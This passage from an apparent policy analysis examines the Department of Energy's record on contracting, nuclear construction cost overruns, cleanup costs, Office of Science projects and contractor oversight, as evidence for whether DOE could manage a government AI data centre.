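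EM can also be generous in judging its contractors. Its Hanford office in Washington state rated the contractor's internal assurance system "effective" without defining the word. According to GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026), the contractor's own review had found that it improperly closed and poorly documented nearly 40 percent of sampled issues in the two most serious categories.

DOE sometimes has trouble awarding contracts. In November 2021 it awarded a single contract to run both Pantex and Y-12, then terminated it after a losing bidder's protest and decided to hold separate competitions. Exchange Monitor's *GAO says more work needed on DOE procurements* describes similar false starts with cleanup contracts at Savannah River and Hanford. Officials confirmed that these false starts were missing from DOE's tracking data.

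In the November 2024 review behind that article, GAO found that DOE had no readily available count of cancelled solicitations and terminated awards for 2017 to 2022. Officials said they were rare. Most of those GAO examined happened partly because DOE changed its requirements, but officials had not looked into why. DOE did better on planning. Across 20 large contracts, its offices followed eight of ten selected practices, but they did not always make an independent government cost estimate, which was one of the other two.

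GAO recommended in 2006 that DOE track how long its contract awards took. GAO closed the recommendation after DOE described what it planned to do. A closed recommendation may therefore mean only that DOE had a credible plan, which is another reason to be careful with the 73 percent.

### Fewer people to supervise the work

More than a fifth of DOE's federal employees left in 2025. A government-wide hiring freeze lasted from January to October, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General, so the department could not easily replace them.

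The situation at EM is worse. In 2024 GAO reported that 17 percent of EM's federal posts were vacant, and that workforce problems had already caused delays, cost overruns and accidents. A GAO staffing review, also called *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (May 2026), found that the vacancy rate was 45 percent by the end of fiscal year 2025. Almost half the vacancies were in mission-critical jobs such as nuclear safety specialist.

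NOTUS reported that all four federal jobs overseeing the nuclear waste repository at Carlsbad, New Mexico, were vacant, as was a related post for a facility director. The repository is the country's only deep underground site for certain kinds of nuclear waste. DOE replied that its Office of Environmental Management "remains fully equipped with the expertise necessary" for its critical projects.

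If staff shortages were contributing to accidents when 17 percent of EM's posts were empty, EM is unlikely to be fully equipped with 45 percent empty. DOE could argue that the vacancy rate exaggerates the problem because EM had more posts than it needed. Contractors also do the cleanup itself and can continue for some time without a federal official watching. In March 2026 DOE also moved about 90 of EM's contracting staff to a central office, which may distribute scarce skills more sensibly but does not add staff.

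### How much weight the label can bear

GAO can list an area as high-risk because it is vulnerable, even if it has not failed. Size makes an area more vulnerable, and DOE is the largest civilian contracting agency in the government. Its nuclear plants are often the first of their kind, so any builder would struggle to estimate their cost.

Other agencies also have similar problems. GAO found cost growth or delays in many major acquisitions at the Defense Department, NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs. The Defense Department alone has five entries on the 2025 list, so if a listing should rule out DOE for AI work, it should rule out the Defense Department too. Skills gaps or staff shortages are part of the reason for 20 of the 38 entries.

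The long stay on the list is stronger evidence, though people can overstate it. GAO says it has removed or narrowed about 53 percent of all the areas it has ever listed. It has narrowed DOE's entry twice, which makes DOE a relative success on that measure. The remaining problems are harder to excuse. NNSA and EM have had the same kind of trouble under secretaries from both parties and with many different contractors, so bad luck is unlikely to explain problems that have lasted 35 years.

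The contractor-run model cannot be the whole explanation, because the Office of Science uses it too and left the list in 2009. One possibility is that nuclear construction and cleanup are harder than the Office of Science's work. If so, the record would have little bearing on an AI data centre, which doesn't handle nuclear material. The other possibility is that NNSA and EM are bad at deciding what they want, estimating what it will cost and supervising the people they hire, all skills that an AI data centre would also need.

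The recent audits better support the second explanation. Nuclear chemistry may explain why a waste treatment plant is late, but not why DOE lacked a count of its own cancelled contracts or why half of EM's task orders had no defined end state. These are ordinary administrative failures, and they would be just as damaging if DOE were buying computers.

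## Cost overruns in the department's largest projects

The most expensive failures in DOE's record are construction projects. The $4.8 billion overrun that GAO reported in 2026 covers 16 NNSA projects, and two buildings at one uranium plant account for almost 80 percent of it. The total leaves out some of NNSA's worst cost growth, because DOE had not yet set the official figure that auditors measure overruns against.

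### How DOE approves a project

DOE's Order 413.3B, *Program and Project Management for the Acquisition of Capital Assets* (2010), set the rules for construction and equipment projects costing more than $50 million. DOE last revised it in June 2023 and replaced it in August 2026 with a new order of the same title that let contractors take charge of more projects. NNSA buys its supercomputers under a separate order that lets it settle some requirements later in the purchase.

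Under Order 413.3B a project passed through five critical decisions (CDs).

| Critical decision | What DOE approves | Cost figure at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CD-0 | The need for a new capability | A rough range |
| CD-1 | The chosen solution | A preliminary range, based on a conceptual design |
| CD-2 | The performance baseline | One total, with a completion date and a defined scope |
| CD-3 | The start of construction | The baseline, updated for any major changes in the final design |
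| CD-4 | Completion, or the start of operations | The final cost, for comparison with the baseline |

At CD-0, the office that wants the project describes what it cannot do, without naming a building that would solve the problem. Before CD-1, someone independent of the contractor that would manage construction must compare the alternatives. The cost range at CD-1 is not a commitment. DOE judges a project against the baseline it sets at CD-2, which includes money for foreseeable risks. NNSA combines CD-2 and CD-3.

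The deputy secretary decided whether to approve projects of $750 million or more, an under secretary decided on those from $100 million up to $750 million, and the head of a programme office decided on the rest, though all of them could delegate some decisions. For any project of at least $100 million, DOE's Office of Project Management had to make its own cost estimate before CD-2 and review the proposed baseline. It made another estimate before construction. The office made its own estimates because a project's owner has a conflict of interest when estimating its cost.

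The order also required a nuclear facility's design to be at least 90 percent complete before DOE set the baseline. Designs for other buildings had to be good enough to give 70 to 90 percent confidence in the baseline. On projects of $750 million or more, a prototype of any new technology had to have worked in realistic conditions.

If a project was going to miss its baseline, the responsible office had to find the root causes and propose remedies. Any cost increase of more than $100 million or half the original baseline, whichever was less, needed the deputy secretary's approval. If the estimate rose more than 50 percent above the top of the CD-1 range before DOE set a baseline, the department had to reconsider its choice of solution.

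These rules are sensible, so the overruns are hard to blame on how they were written. But DOE could "tailor" them to a particular project, and it did so for NNSA's most expensive one.

### What counts as an overrun

The usual formula is:

cost overrun = (current cost − baseline) ÷ baseline

The size of an overrun depends heavily on the starting figure. The Uranium Processing Facility (UPF) at Y-12, which will process enriched uranium for nuclear weapons and naval reactor fuel, is one example. GAO's *Modernizing the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025) traces its estimates over twenty years, up to the $10.35 billion that DOE approved in December 2024. That is an overrun of 59 percent against the 2018 baseline of $6.5 billion, and growth of 841 percent from the first estimate of $1.1 billion.

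| Starting figure for the UPF | Amount | Growth to $10.35 billion |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate, 2004 | $1.1 billion | 841% |
| Top of the 2007 range | $3.5 billion | 196% |
| Top of the 2010 range | $6.5 billion | 59% |
| Performance baseline, March 2018 | $6.5 billion | 59% |
| Revised baseline, December 2024 | $10.35 billion | 0% |

The last row is zero because setting a new baseline removes the old overrun from the reported figure. GAO avoids this problem by comparing projects with their original baselines.

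The 841 percent figure is partly unfair to DOE because it is measured from an estimate made before there was a proper design, and nobody should have treated that estimate as a price. But it also understates the overrun, because the 2004 plan would have replaced four old buildings and the plant now under construction will replace only one of them.

Inflation explains part of the growth. If prices had risen by a steady 3 percent a year, the 2004 estimate would be worth about $2.0 billion in 2024 dollars, and the growth since 2004 would fall to about 420 percent. The 2018 baseline would be worth about $7.9 billion, and the overrun would fall to about 30 percent.

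The adjustment to the 2018 baseline is too large. NNSA states these figures in "then-year" dollars, so the baseline already included the inflation that planners expected during construction. Only inflation beyond that should be deducted from the overrun. On these assumptions, a fair figure for the overrun is between 30 and 59 percent.

Measuring overruns from the baseline also leaves out any cost growth before the baseline was set. GAO's table shows no overrun for two projects whose baselines exceeded the top of their earlier cost ranges. The baseline NNSA set in November 2024 for installing plutonium analysis equipment at Los Alamos was about $500 million above its range, and the baseline for a plant at Savannah River that will dilute surplus plutonium was almost $400 million above its range.

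Overruns are measured against a project's baseline, so the official $4.8 billion overrun for the whole portfolio excludes cost growth in projects without one. Two such projects are NNSA's planned lithium plant at Y-12 and its main plutonium building at Savannah River. Together they are now likely to cost at least $15 billion more than the tops of their preliminary cost ranges, which is about three times the official overrun.

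Six of the 16 projects were on cost and on schedule in June 2025, according to GAO, but three of them had only just received baselines, and NNSA was considering or preparing new baselines for the other three. The remaining ten were all over their cost baselines, nine of them by more than 20 percent. NNSA's target is to finish 90 percent of its projects within 10 percent of the baseline.

The schedule figure, by contrast, overstates the delay. GAO reported that delays across the portfolio had grown from 9 years to 30, but it added up the delays of every project. That counts about six years for each of the two main UPF buildings, or about twelve in total, although they are being built at the same time and the UPF as a whole is six years late to finish construction.

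### Hanford and the mixed-oxide fuel plant

The Hanford site in Washington state has about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in underground tanks, left over from making plutonium for weapons. In December 2000 DOE hired Bechtel to build a plant that would turn the waste into glass, at a cost of about $4.3 billion. By 2006 the estimate was about $12.3 billion, and in 2016 it reached $16.8 billion, roughly four times the original figure. The 2016 estimate did not include a reliable price for finishing the buildings that would handle the most radioactive waste.

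Bechtel designed and built the plant at the same time, hoping to finish sooner. Long after crews had poured the concrete, engineers were still working on basic questions: whether the waste would mix properly in its tanks and whether hydrogen could build up and explode. In 2012 DOE stopped most work on the building that would separate the waste for treatment, because the answers were not good enough. The part of the plant that handles less radioactive waste began making glass in October 2025.

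GAO has advised DOE to pause work on one of Hanford's treatment facilities until it takes steps that include considering an independent analysis of its options for high-level waste. The recommendation was still open in July 2026, according to the news site Legis1. DOE might therefore be spending money on a building that it would need to change in light of the analysis.

The mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel plant at Savannah River was meant to turn surplus weapons plutonium into fuel for commercial reactors. NNSA started construction in 2007 with a baseline cost of $4.8 billion. By 2012 the contractor estimated the cost at $7.7 billion, and in 2016 DOE estimated $17.2 billion, with completion in 2048. DOE cancelled the plant in 2018 after spending more than $5 billion.

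GAO concluded in 2014 that one cause of the overrun was that DOE approved the cost estimate before the design was complete. Limited annual funding was another cause. The 2016 estimate assumed that Congress would provide only about $350 million a year, which would slow the project and mean paying managers, guards and engineers for longer. The contractor disputed DOE's figure and thought it could finish for much less. Nobody can now settle that dispute, but even the contractor's 2012 figure was 60 percent above the baseline.

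NNSA spent $730 million designing a companion plant to take weapon cores apart and prepare the plutonium. In January 2012, before construction began, it cancelled the plant because of its high cost.

### The Uranium Processing Facility

DOE first had to decide what work the Uranium Processing Facility (UPF) would do. In 2010 it estimated the cost at $4.2 billion to $6.5 billion, and the Army Corps of Engineers then challenged that range with its own estimate. In June 2012 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) responded by removing laboratory work, machining and weapon assembly from the plan and planning to keep three old buildings in use for at least another twenty years instead. Within months the contractor found that the equipment left in the plan would not fit in the building it had designed, and that the roof would have to be about 13 feet higher.

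By the time NNSA set the baseline for the Uranium Processing Facility in March 2018, it had corrected the obvious mistakes. The design was about 90 percent complete, as the order required, and the contractor rated every new technology as ready. The project still ran 59 percent over its cost baseline, which is strong evidence that a nearly complete design is not enough to prevent overruns.

According to NNSA's investigation, the contractor, Consolidated Nuclear Security, forecast costs badly and revised its plans so often that the revisions masked its performance. It left incentives and penalties out of key subcontracts, and equipment arrived late. It also told NNSA about the overruns too late for the agency to include them in an annual budget request, which is partly why the project then ran short of money.

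Some of the causes were outside the contractor's control. Covid-19 measures, such as extra buses so that workers could sit apart, added costs. Qualified workers were scarce, and suppliers able to meet nuclear quality standards performed worse than before. By July 2025 NNSA had carried out 19 of the 20 remedies it had promised, but outside reviewers were still worried about the system that tracks the project's cost and progress.

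The formula for overruns excludes the costs that a delay causes elsewhere. NNSA expects the UPF to be fully running in 2034. Until then, workers will process uranium in Building 9212, which dates from 1945 and does not meet modern safety codes for earthquakes or high winds. GAO reported that the contractor expects to spend about $463 million to keep the building operating safely until 2035.

### Plutonium pits at Savannah River and Los Alamos

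A pit is the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon. NNSA plans to make 80 a year, 30 at Los Alamos and 50 at Savannah River, inside the unfinished MOX building. When NNSA chose this option in June 2021, it expected the whole Savannah River project to cost between $6.9 billion and $11.1 billion. In its budget request for fiscal year 2026, NNSA estimated that the main building alone would cost more than $22 billion and be completed in September 2035. Officials told GAO that this date may also slip.

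NNSA had added space for future work and changed the design so that one failure could not stop production. The contractor struggled to hire qualified design engineers and missed its targets. Bids for gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle plutonium, were about 40 percent higher than planned.

A training centre next door is an even clearer case of changing requirements. NNSA first expected to spend $370 million converting a warehouse into a place where staff could practise without nuclear material. It then decided that the practice equipment should be nearly identical to the real equipment, and the expected cost rose to more than $2 billion. In August 2025 it dropped some of the requirements for the training gloveboxes, which officials said reduced the cost significantly. NNSA could have weighed the benefit of that realism against its cost before adding it to the plan.

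In October 2024, DOE also loosened the design rule for the main building, allowing the project to set a baseline when the design is 60 percent complete instead of 90 and to start some construction even before that. Officials say the usual reviews can take about a year and that most of the final design will be complete before NNSA approves full construction. The argument for saving time is reasonable, but the building is half-finished partly because DOE took the same shortcut there in 2007.

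Los Alamos is fitting new equipment into a plutonium plant that is already in use. The two main projects, which remove old equipment and install new, have baselines of $529 million and $1.86 billion. In April 2024 NNSA rearranged the work to reach 30 pits a year by December 2028, moving less urgent items into a later project that now covers 113 pieces of equipment instead of 59. Officials expect the main installation project to cost slightly more than its baseline and the later project to exceed its preliminary cost range.

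The projects also compete for the same rooms. A new fire alarm system for the plutonium plant is 17 months late, partly because pit work has priority there. A single schedule for the whole programme would make such conflicts easier to spot. GAO recommended one in 2020, but NNSA still did not have it as of September 2025. NNSA also had no full estimate of pit production's lifetime cost, although the three largest pit projects alone come to more than $24 billion.

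### The cleanup bill

These overruns are small compared with EM's estimate for the remaining cleanup, which is $641 billion to $840 billion. The difference between the low and high figures is about 40 times NNSA's official overrun. According to Legis1, DOE's environmental liability, the amount the government records for future cleanup, is $538.6 billion, more than 80 percent of the federal total.

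In March 2026 GAO reported that the cost of EM's most expensive construction and demolition projects had grown by more than $2 billion since 2022, and that the cost of EM's most expensive continuing activities, such as treating contaminated soil, had grown by about $75 billion. EM replied that it already knew about the increases and had included them in estimates it gave to Congress. This reply does not explain why costs rose, though it is a fair defence against the charge of hiding the increases. GAO found that EM could not fully analyse the causes, partly because key project documents were missing from DOE's central database.

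Several of the possible savings are far larger than any overrun at NNSA. Hanford could save up to $210 billion by setting its remaining low-activity waste in grout, a cement-like material, instead of glass. Grouting closed tanks there could save $18 billion, and a better plan for high-level waste could save tens of billions more. More efficient shipping of another type of waste, contaminated with elements such as plutonium, would save $700 million.

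These savings are uncertain. The largest is an upper limit, and Washington state, which has long preferred glass, has a say in the cleanup at Hanford. Several sites also haven't chosen a final cleanup method, which could raise costs. But if even a quarter of the $210 billion is achievable, choosing grout over glass would save about ten times the total overrun on NNSA's 16 projects. DOE's most expensive mistakes may therefore be in deciding what to build, rather than in how contractors build it.

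### How much of this is DOE's fault

Large nuclear projects go over budget almost everywhere. Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher at Oxford, has collected cost data on thousands of big projects. His book with Dan Gardner, *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), gives average overruns after inflation of 120 percent for nuclear power plants and 238 percent for nuclear waste storage. The UPF's 59 percent is rather good by that standard. Private companies ran the project to build two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, and the reactors still cost more than twice the original estimate and opened about seven years late.

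The comparison makes DOE look slightly better than it should, because a baseline that rests on a 90 percent complete design should be more accurate than the figure many builders have when they commit to a plant. Cost growth at Hanford and the MOX plant, where DOE committed itself much earlier, was about 290 and 260 percent before adjusting for inflation.

Some of the causes would affect anyone building a plant of this kind. Few suppliers can make gloveboxes to nuclear standards, and NNSA's own projects compete for their time. Experienced nuclear engineers are scarce. Testing a new process may also reveal problems that design drawings could not have shown. NNSA waived the requirement for proven technology for an underground X-ray machine in Nevada because proving the technology would have meant building almost the entire machine.

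Early estimates based on immature designs are mostly DOE's responsibility. Nobody can know the final cost of a first-of-a-kind plant at the start, but DOE can choose whether to commit before it learns more. Flyvbjerg attributes low early estimates partly to optimism and partly to people who want a project approved and know that a realistic estimate might prevent that. Both can affect a laboratory or a programme office as easily as a private developer.

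The planned lithium plant at Y-12 is the best test of whether nuclear work explains the overruns, because it will not handle nuclear material. NNSA's preliminary cost estimate was $871 million to $1.5 billion, and officials now expect the plant to cost more than $6 billion unless they reduce its scope. They told GAO that the early design did not fully account for the hazards of the material the plant will handle, the utilities available at the site, or building code requirements for fire protection and emergency exits, all of which a competent builder of ordinary factories would be expected to check.

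DOE is also largely responsible for changing requirements, as the training centre shows. Some changes come from outside. For example, a law phasing out certain refrigerants forced the plutonium dilution project to redesign its air conditioning, though the project had enough money in reserve to cover the cost.

Uneven funding has disrupted DOE projects, as it does many public projects. Work on the plutonium analysis equipment at Los Alamos stopped from 2016 to 2022, and NNSA cut $125 million from its 2025 request for the Nevada X-ray machine to pay for more urgent work. DOE cannot control what Congress provides, but overruns also cause funding gaps, so a late or dishonest forecast on one project can delay another whose managers did nothing wrong. In May 2025 NNSA put a uranium recycling project at Y-12 on hold because other projects, including some at the same site, had gone over budget.

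Blame for weak contractor incentives is harder to assign. A fixed price would move the risk of an overrun from DOE to the contractor, but few companies would offer one for a plant that nobody has built before. Westinghouse promised to limit the price of the Vogtle reactors and went bankrupt in 2017. Late warnings are less excusable. The contractor that told NNSA too late about the UPF's overruns also gave no formal alert when a security project at the same site first had problems.

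DOE is responsible for its shortage of federal expertise, which makes the other problems worse. A congressional staff member told the construction trade magazine ENR that NNSA tends to promise a $1.2 billion building that ends up costing $6 billion, and doubted that the agency had the expertise "to fully scope these massive projects". Critics in Congress may exaggerate, but the lithium plant's costs fit that description almost exactly.

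NNSA's handling of another Nevada project supports the criticism. In April 2023 one of its engineers questioned the fire extinguishing system for new underground laboratory space. NNSA paused the design for four months while a committee reviewed and approved the system. A different NNSA office then objected to the cost, and in April 2025 the agency dropped the system. The question was worth raising, but an organisation with clear technical authority would not have needed two years to answer it.

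NNSA has also not fully reported its cost overruns to Congress. The law requires it to notify Congress when a construction project's cost grows well beyond its baseline, and to explain the causes. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025) found that seven projects had passed the threshold and that NNSA had sent notifications and explanations for only two.

DOE was due to review a new baseline for the Nevada X-ray machine in May 2025, but resignations at headquarters that year made it hard to form review teams, so officials moved the review to early 2026. By then the machine's expected cost had risen from $1.8 billion to about $2.2 billion, partly because the original baseline had left out the work of assembling and testing its parts.

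## Projects that kept to their budgets

The Office of Science uses the same kind of laboratory contract as NNSA, yet most of its construction projects have stayed close to budget. In May 2008 GAO reviewed 42 projects that the office had finished or had under way between fiscal years 2003 and 2007. Of the 27 finished projects, 24 met their original cost targets, 21 finished on time, and only two were both late and over budget.

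These results helped get the office off the high-risk list. In its January 2009 update, GAO attributed the results to committed leaders, staff with the right skills, and rigorous use of DOE's project rules. The same update covered 12 major construction projects, 10 of them belonging to NNSA or EM. Nine of the 12 had exceeded their original cost or schedule estimates, with cost increases ranging from $79 million to $7.9 billion.

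### How hard the test was

In 2008, GAO counted a project as within budget if it ran less than 10 percent over, in line with DOE's own goal and White House guidance. The Spallation Neutron Source, a research facility at Oak Ridge, met that standard at about 5 percent over. A year earlier, GAO had listed the same project as over its baseline when it was 2 percent over. The 10 percent margin may therefore explain some of the gap between the Office of Science and the rest of DOE, though an increase of $7.9 billion would exceed any reasonable margin.

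Most of the projects were also small. Just over half of the finished ones cost less than $11 million and covered work such as replacing air conditioning or electrical equipment. All 18 finished projects that cost under $20 million met their cost targets. The other nine each cost more than $50 million, and three of them missed their targets. Only one of the 42 projects cost more than $750 million, the threshold GAO later set for the NNSA and EM projects on its list.

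The test also did not account for overestimates. Fermilab finished one detector upgrade for $10.9 million against a target of $30.4 million, which counts as a success even though either the estimate was badly wrong or the project shrank.

GAO left out information technology purchases, so its review doesn't cover supercomputers, the closest thing DOE buys to an AI data centre. It also left out projects that were suspended when it chose its sample, which were probably more likely than the others to be in trouble.

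The table shows six of the larger projects. The figures for the stellarator, a fusion experiment at Princeton, are forecasts from February 2008.

| Project | Planned cost | Actual cost | Difference | Planned finish | Actual finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Nanophase Materials Sciences, Oak Ridge | $65.0 million | $64.7 million | −0.4% | September 2006 | August 2006 |
| Center for Integrated Nanotechnologies, Sandia and Los Alamos | $75.8 million | $75.75 million | −0.1% | May 2007 | May 2007 |
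| Spallation Neutron Source, Oak Ridge | $1,332.8 million | $1,405.0 million | +5.4% | September 2005 | May 2006 |
| Neutrinos at the Main Injector, Fermilab | $136.1 million | $168.0 million | +23% | September 2003 | February 2005 |
| Large Area Telescope, SLAC | $121.2 million | $188.1 million | +55% | March 2006 | February 2006 |
| National Compact Stellarator Experiment, Princeton | $86.3 million | $165.0 million | +91% | May 2008 | December 2012 |

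The telescope, a satellite instrument, is weaker evidence of poor management than it first appears. Its cost rose partly because the French space agency withdrew and SLAC had to buy a component that France had promised to supply. DOE's own contribution rose from $37 million to $45 million.

### Reviews by people who build similar machines

At the time, DOE's rules required the office responsible for a project to organise one or two independent reviews over the project's life. The Office of Science held many more. For example, it held 17 reviews of each of the three American contributions to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva.

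A review panel had up to 30 members from laboratories and field sites other than the one building the project. They checked the design, cost estimate, schedule, purchasing plans and staffing, and whether the team had dealt with problems earlier panels found. At the first collider review, the panel decided that the teams had set aside too little money for surprises and told them to raise their estimates. All three projects then stayed within 2 percent of their committed costs, but they ran late, partly because of tunnelling problems on the European side.

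The Center for Nanophase Materials Sciences, where researchers study materials at close to the scale of atoms, had four reviews instead of the required two. Reviewers doubted that its clean room would keep out enough dust and microbes, and that the team had priced it correctly. They suggested hiring a consultant, and the team made many changes to the plans. The building was still finished a month early and slightly under budget.

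Reviewers who have built similar machines can tell when an estimate is too low. DOE's central project office told GAO that it relied on these panels for technical questions beyond its expertise. The reviewers may also have been strict out of self-interest, because an overrun at one laboratory leaves less money for research at the others.

The evidence that the reviews caused the good results is limited, and consists largely of the opinions of officials and project managers. The office also reviewed the projects that failed, including the Princeton stellarator, whose expected cost nearly doubled.

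The office's leaders responded firmly to that failure. The under secretary for science asked an outside advisory committee whether to continue the stellarator, and wrote that "all options, including termination of the project, must be considered". By contrast, NNSA's MOX plant project continued for six years after its contractor estimated the cost at 60 percent above the baseline.

Managers of more successful projects felt the pressure too. The manager in charge of building a $72 million nanoscience centre at Argonne told GAO that officials were "breathing down our necks" to keep it on time and within budget. The project was completed exactly on schedule and on budget.

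The office also took care with staffing. Laboratories usually paired a scientist with a professional project manager, and they borrowed experts from one another. When early work on the Spallation Neutron Source went badly, Oak Ridge replaced the project manager and offered recruiting bonuses to attract experienced people.

The Office of Science kept most of its projects on budget despite funding and staffing problems similar to those at NNSA and EM, so steadier funding does not explain its success. An upgrade to an X-ray source at SLAC took over a year longer than planned and cost 9 percent more after money arrived slowly. In fiscal year 2008 the office received $10.7 million of the $160 million it had requested for ITER, an international fusion project. Its federal workforce had also shrunk by almost 15 percent since 1999.

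### The Spallation Neutron Source

The Spallation Neutron Source fires protons at a metal target to release neutrons, which scientists use to study the structure of materials. It was the most expensive project in the review by a wide margin. It came in 5.4 percent over budget and eight months late, far better than NNSA's Uranium Processing Facility, which is 59 percent over budget.

But the project met its target partly by cutting several items, including five scientific instruments. In 2001 DOE's inspector general concluded that the office had compromised the machine's scientific goals to avoid asking Congress for more money. The office replied that the ten instruments in the original plan were only placeholders, and that the five it had chosen were technically better. GAO could not determine who was right because the project's goals were too vague.

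By 2008 Oak Ridge had a separate $68.5 million project under way to build more instruments for the facility. Adding that sum to the original project's cost would bring the overrun to 10.6 percent, just outside the margin. This is a harsh way to count, since nobody may have had some of the new instruments in mind at the start. But it suggests that a project can look on budget because another project pays for what it left out.

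Daniel Lehman, the official in charge of the reviews, defended such cuts as responsible project management, with some justification. When construction bids at Argonne came in high, the laboratory dropped a plan to remove some old pipes, and nobody suggested that science suffered. A cut is a problem only when the project's goals are too vague for anyone to tell what was lost.

### Fermilab's neutrino projects

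Neutrinos are particles that pass through almost anything, so physicists can send a beam of them through hundreds of miles of rock to a distant detector. Two Fermilab projects of this kind have gone over their planned costs.

The first, Neutrinos at the Main Injector, sent a beam from Illinois to a mine in Minnesota. DOE set its cost target before engineers had finished the design, and the design did not fully account for conditions underground. The managers had little experience of tunnelling, and they brought in qualified staff only after the contractor ran into technical and safety problems. The project involved no plutonium, but its mistakes were much the same as those NNSA and EM have made with nuclear plants.

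The second project, the Long-Baseline Neutrino Facility and Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment (LBNF/DUNE), is far larger. It will send neutrinos from Fermilab to detectors nearly a mile underground in South Dakota. According to the encyclopedia article *Long Baseline Neutrino Experiment*, DOE first approved an $850 million version with the distant detectors on the surface. By 2015 the design had the detectors underground, and the estimate was between $1.26 billion and $1.86 billion. The plan was to have the beam running in 2026.

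The estimate rose again in 2020. AIP reported that foreign partners had contributed less than DOE expected and that construction in South Dakota had become more expensive. The current plan totals $3.277 billion, 76 percent above the top of the 2015 range.

DOE's head of high energy physics, Regina Rameika, told physicists in *HEP to DPF* (2026) that the total must rise further because the buildings and other conventional construction at the Fermilab end had come in at twice the planned cost. The plan also assumed $305 million of funding in each of fiscal years 2025 and 2026, but Congress provided $251 million and $260 million, according to the DOE Office of Science's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. Slides by Fermilab's director, Holtkamp (2026), give 2031 as the goal for the beam, five years later than in the old plan. In November 2026 crews were assembling the steel frames that will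 hold the detectors, according to Fermilab's *Construction begins on massive underground neutrino experiment* (2026).

Sanford Lab, which hosts the detectors, says the excavation of the three huge caverns in South Dakota won an industry award in 2026. Tunnelling had been the main trouble in the earlier project, so the laboratory may have learned from it. The award does not show that the excavation was inexpensive.

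The $3.277 billion comes from a plan at the CD-1 stage, so cost growth above that figure would not count as an overrun under the usual formula.

Other physicists are already losing research money. Rameika classes project spending as non-discretionary, and operating costs are rising. In 2026 DOE's budget for high energy physics fell by 2 percent, but funding for research at the laboratories fell by 15 percent.

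### What a fair comparison would need

The Office of Science's record confirms that an M&O contract alone is not enough to cause large overruns, though it could still contribute to them. Reimbursing costs may do a lot of harm when no outside experts can judge the price of the work, but little otherwise.

GAO drew its contrast mainly with the Office of Environmental Management. That comparison is less useful because most cleanup work is not done under management and operating contracts, so the type of contract differs as well as the results.

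Another problem with the comparison is that NNSA builds very different things. In October 2026 it set a baseline of $23.5 billion for the main plutonium building at Savannah River, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026). That is about six times the combined value of all 42 projects in the 2008 review. Plutonium work also requires gloveboxes, heavy security and suppliers who can meet nuclear standards. NNSA has less room to cut scope as well, because a pit factory needs every step of the process to make pits, while a neutron source can do good science with five instruments.

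A fair comparison would match projects by size, hazard and how new the technology was. It would measure them from the same design stage, allow the same margin, and check that each project delivered what was promised. Ideally the projects would also come from the same years, because construction price trends in 2005 and 2022 were very different.

The Center for Integrated Nanotechnologies meets some of these conditions. It was an Office of Science project, but its buildings are at Sandia and Los Alamos, which are NNSA laboratories. It finished on time and $50,000 under budget. Weapons laboratories can evidently host a project that keeps to its budget when the building is modest and contains no plutonium. One project is not enough to tell whether it succeeded because the work was easier or because it was an Office of Science project.

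Among larger projects, the closest match for LBNF/DUNE is probably NNSA's planned lithium plant at Y-12. Both cost billions, and neither handles nuclear material. LBNF/DUNE's cost has grown so far by 76 percent from the top of its preliminary range, while the lithium plant's has grown by at least 300 percent. The match is imperfect, since lithium processing has chemical hazards and foreign partners are paying for part of LBNF/DUNE. Still, LBNF/DUNE is a bad case for the Office of Science, and its cost has grown much less than the NNSA plant's, which suggests that easier work doesn't fully explain the office's better record.

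The office's advantage is clearest on projects costing less than $100 million. The evidence on projects above $1 billion consists of one success, which was completed with fewer instruments than planned, and one project in serious trouble. The next test is the Electron-Ion Collider at Brookhaven, which DOE expects to cost between $1.7 billion and $2.8 billion. A large government AI data centre would also cost billions, so the office's good results on smaller projects, such as laboratories and air conditioning, are a weak reason to expect the data centre to be built on budget.

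## How closely to supervise contractors

The Office of Science reviewed its projects far more often than the rules required, and most stayed on budget. NNSA's projects also pass through many reviews and approvals, yet most have overrun. The kind of checking may therefore matter more than the amount.

DOE can supervise a contractor in two ways. Under transactional oversight, federal officials review individual actions. They approve a purchase, a pay rise or a trip in advance, or check whether the contractor followed each procedure on a list. Under outcome-based oversight, they agree on goals, leave the methods to the contractor and judge the results.

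Transactional oversight can stop a bad decision before it does harm, but it is slow and can miss problems that no rule covers. Paul Golan, who managed DOE's site office at SLAC, said in Physics Today's *Can a trusting relationship between DOE and its labs be restored?* (2017) that advance approval from DOE often took weeks or months. He described the old approach as tracking 500 metrics and assuming that "as long as all these metrics stay green we've done our job". Detailed approval also blurs responsibility, because a contractor can defend a poor decision by pointing out that DOE signed it.

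Outcome-based oversight is cheaper and lets a laboratory find better methods. But DOE may learn of a failure only after the money is spent, and it needs goals clear enough that it can tell when a contractor misses them. Results are also a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. A uranium store can have broken alarms and still have had no break-ins. Similarly, if a laboratory hosted an AI company's unreleased model, the absence of a known theft would be little evidence that the model was secure.

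### Two security failures

In 1999 a congressional committee reported that China had obtained secret information about American nuclear warheads. Investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist who had copied weapons design codes onto an unsecured computer network and portable tapes. Prosecutors never charged him with spying, and in 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret information. But the laboratory had failed to notice the copying for years.

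A panel of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, led by former senator Warren Rudman, blamed both the laboratories and the department. It found that many laboratory staff treated security as a nuisance. It also found that so many offices at the department shared responsibility for security that nobody was clearly in charge, and that officials had failed to act on repeated warnings. The panel doubted that the department could reform itself and wanted a more independent agency to run the weapons programme.

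Congress created NNSA that October. GAO describes the new agency as a response to long-standing problems in how DOE managed nuclear weapons work. The sites kept the same kind of contract, but the contractors now answered to both the department and an agency inside it.

In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12 and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium. They painted slogans on it before a guard stopped them. The department's inspector general reported that guards had responded badly to the alarms, that an important camera had been broken for months, and that staff had grown used to false alarms. One company guarded the site while another maintained the cameras and sensors.

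Besides the contractors' failures, the inspector general criticised federal officials, who had relied on the contractors' own assurance systems. Some officials believed they were supposed to watch the contractors but not intervene.

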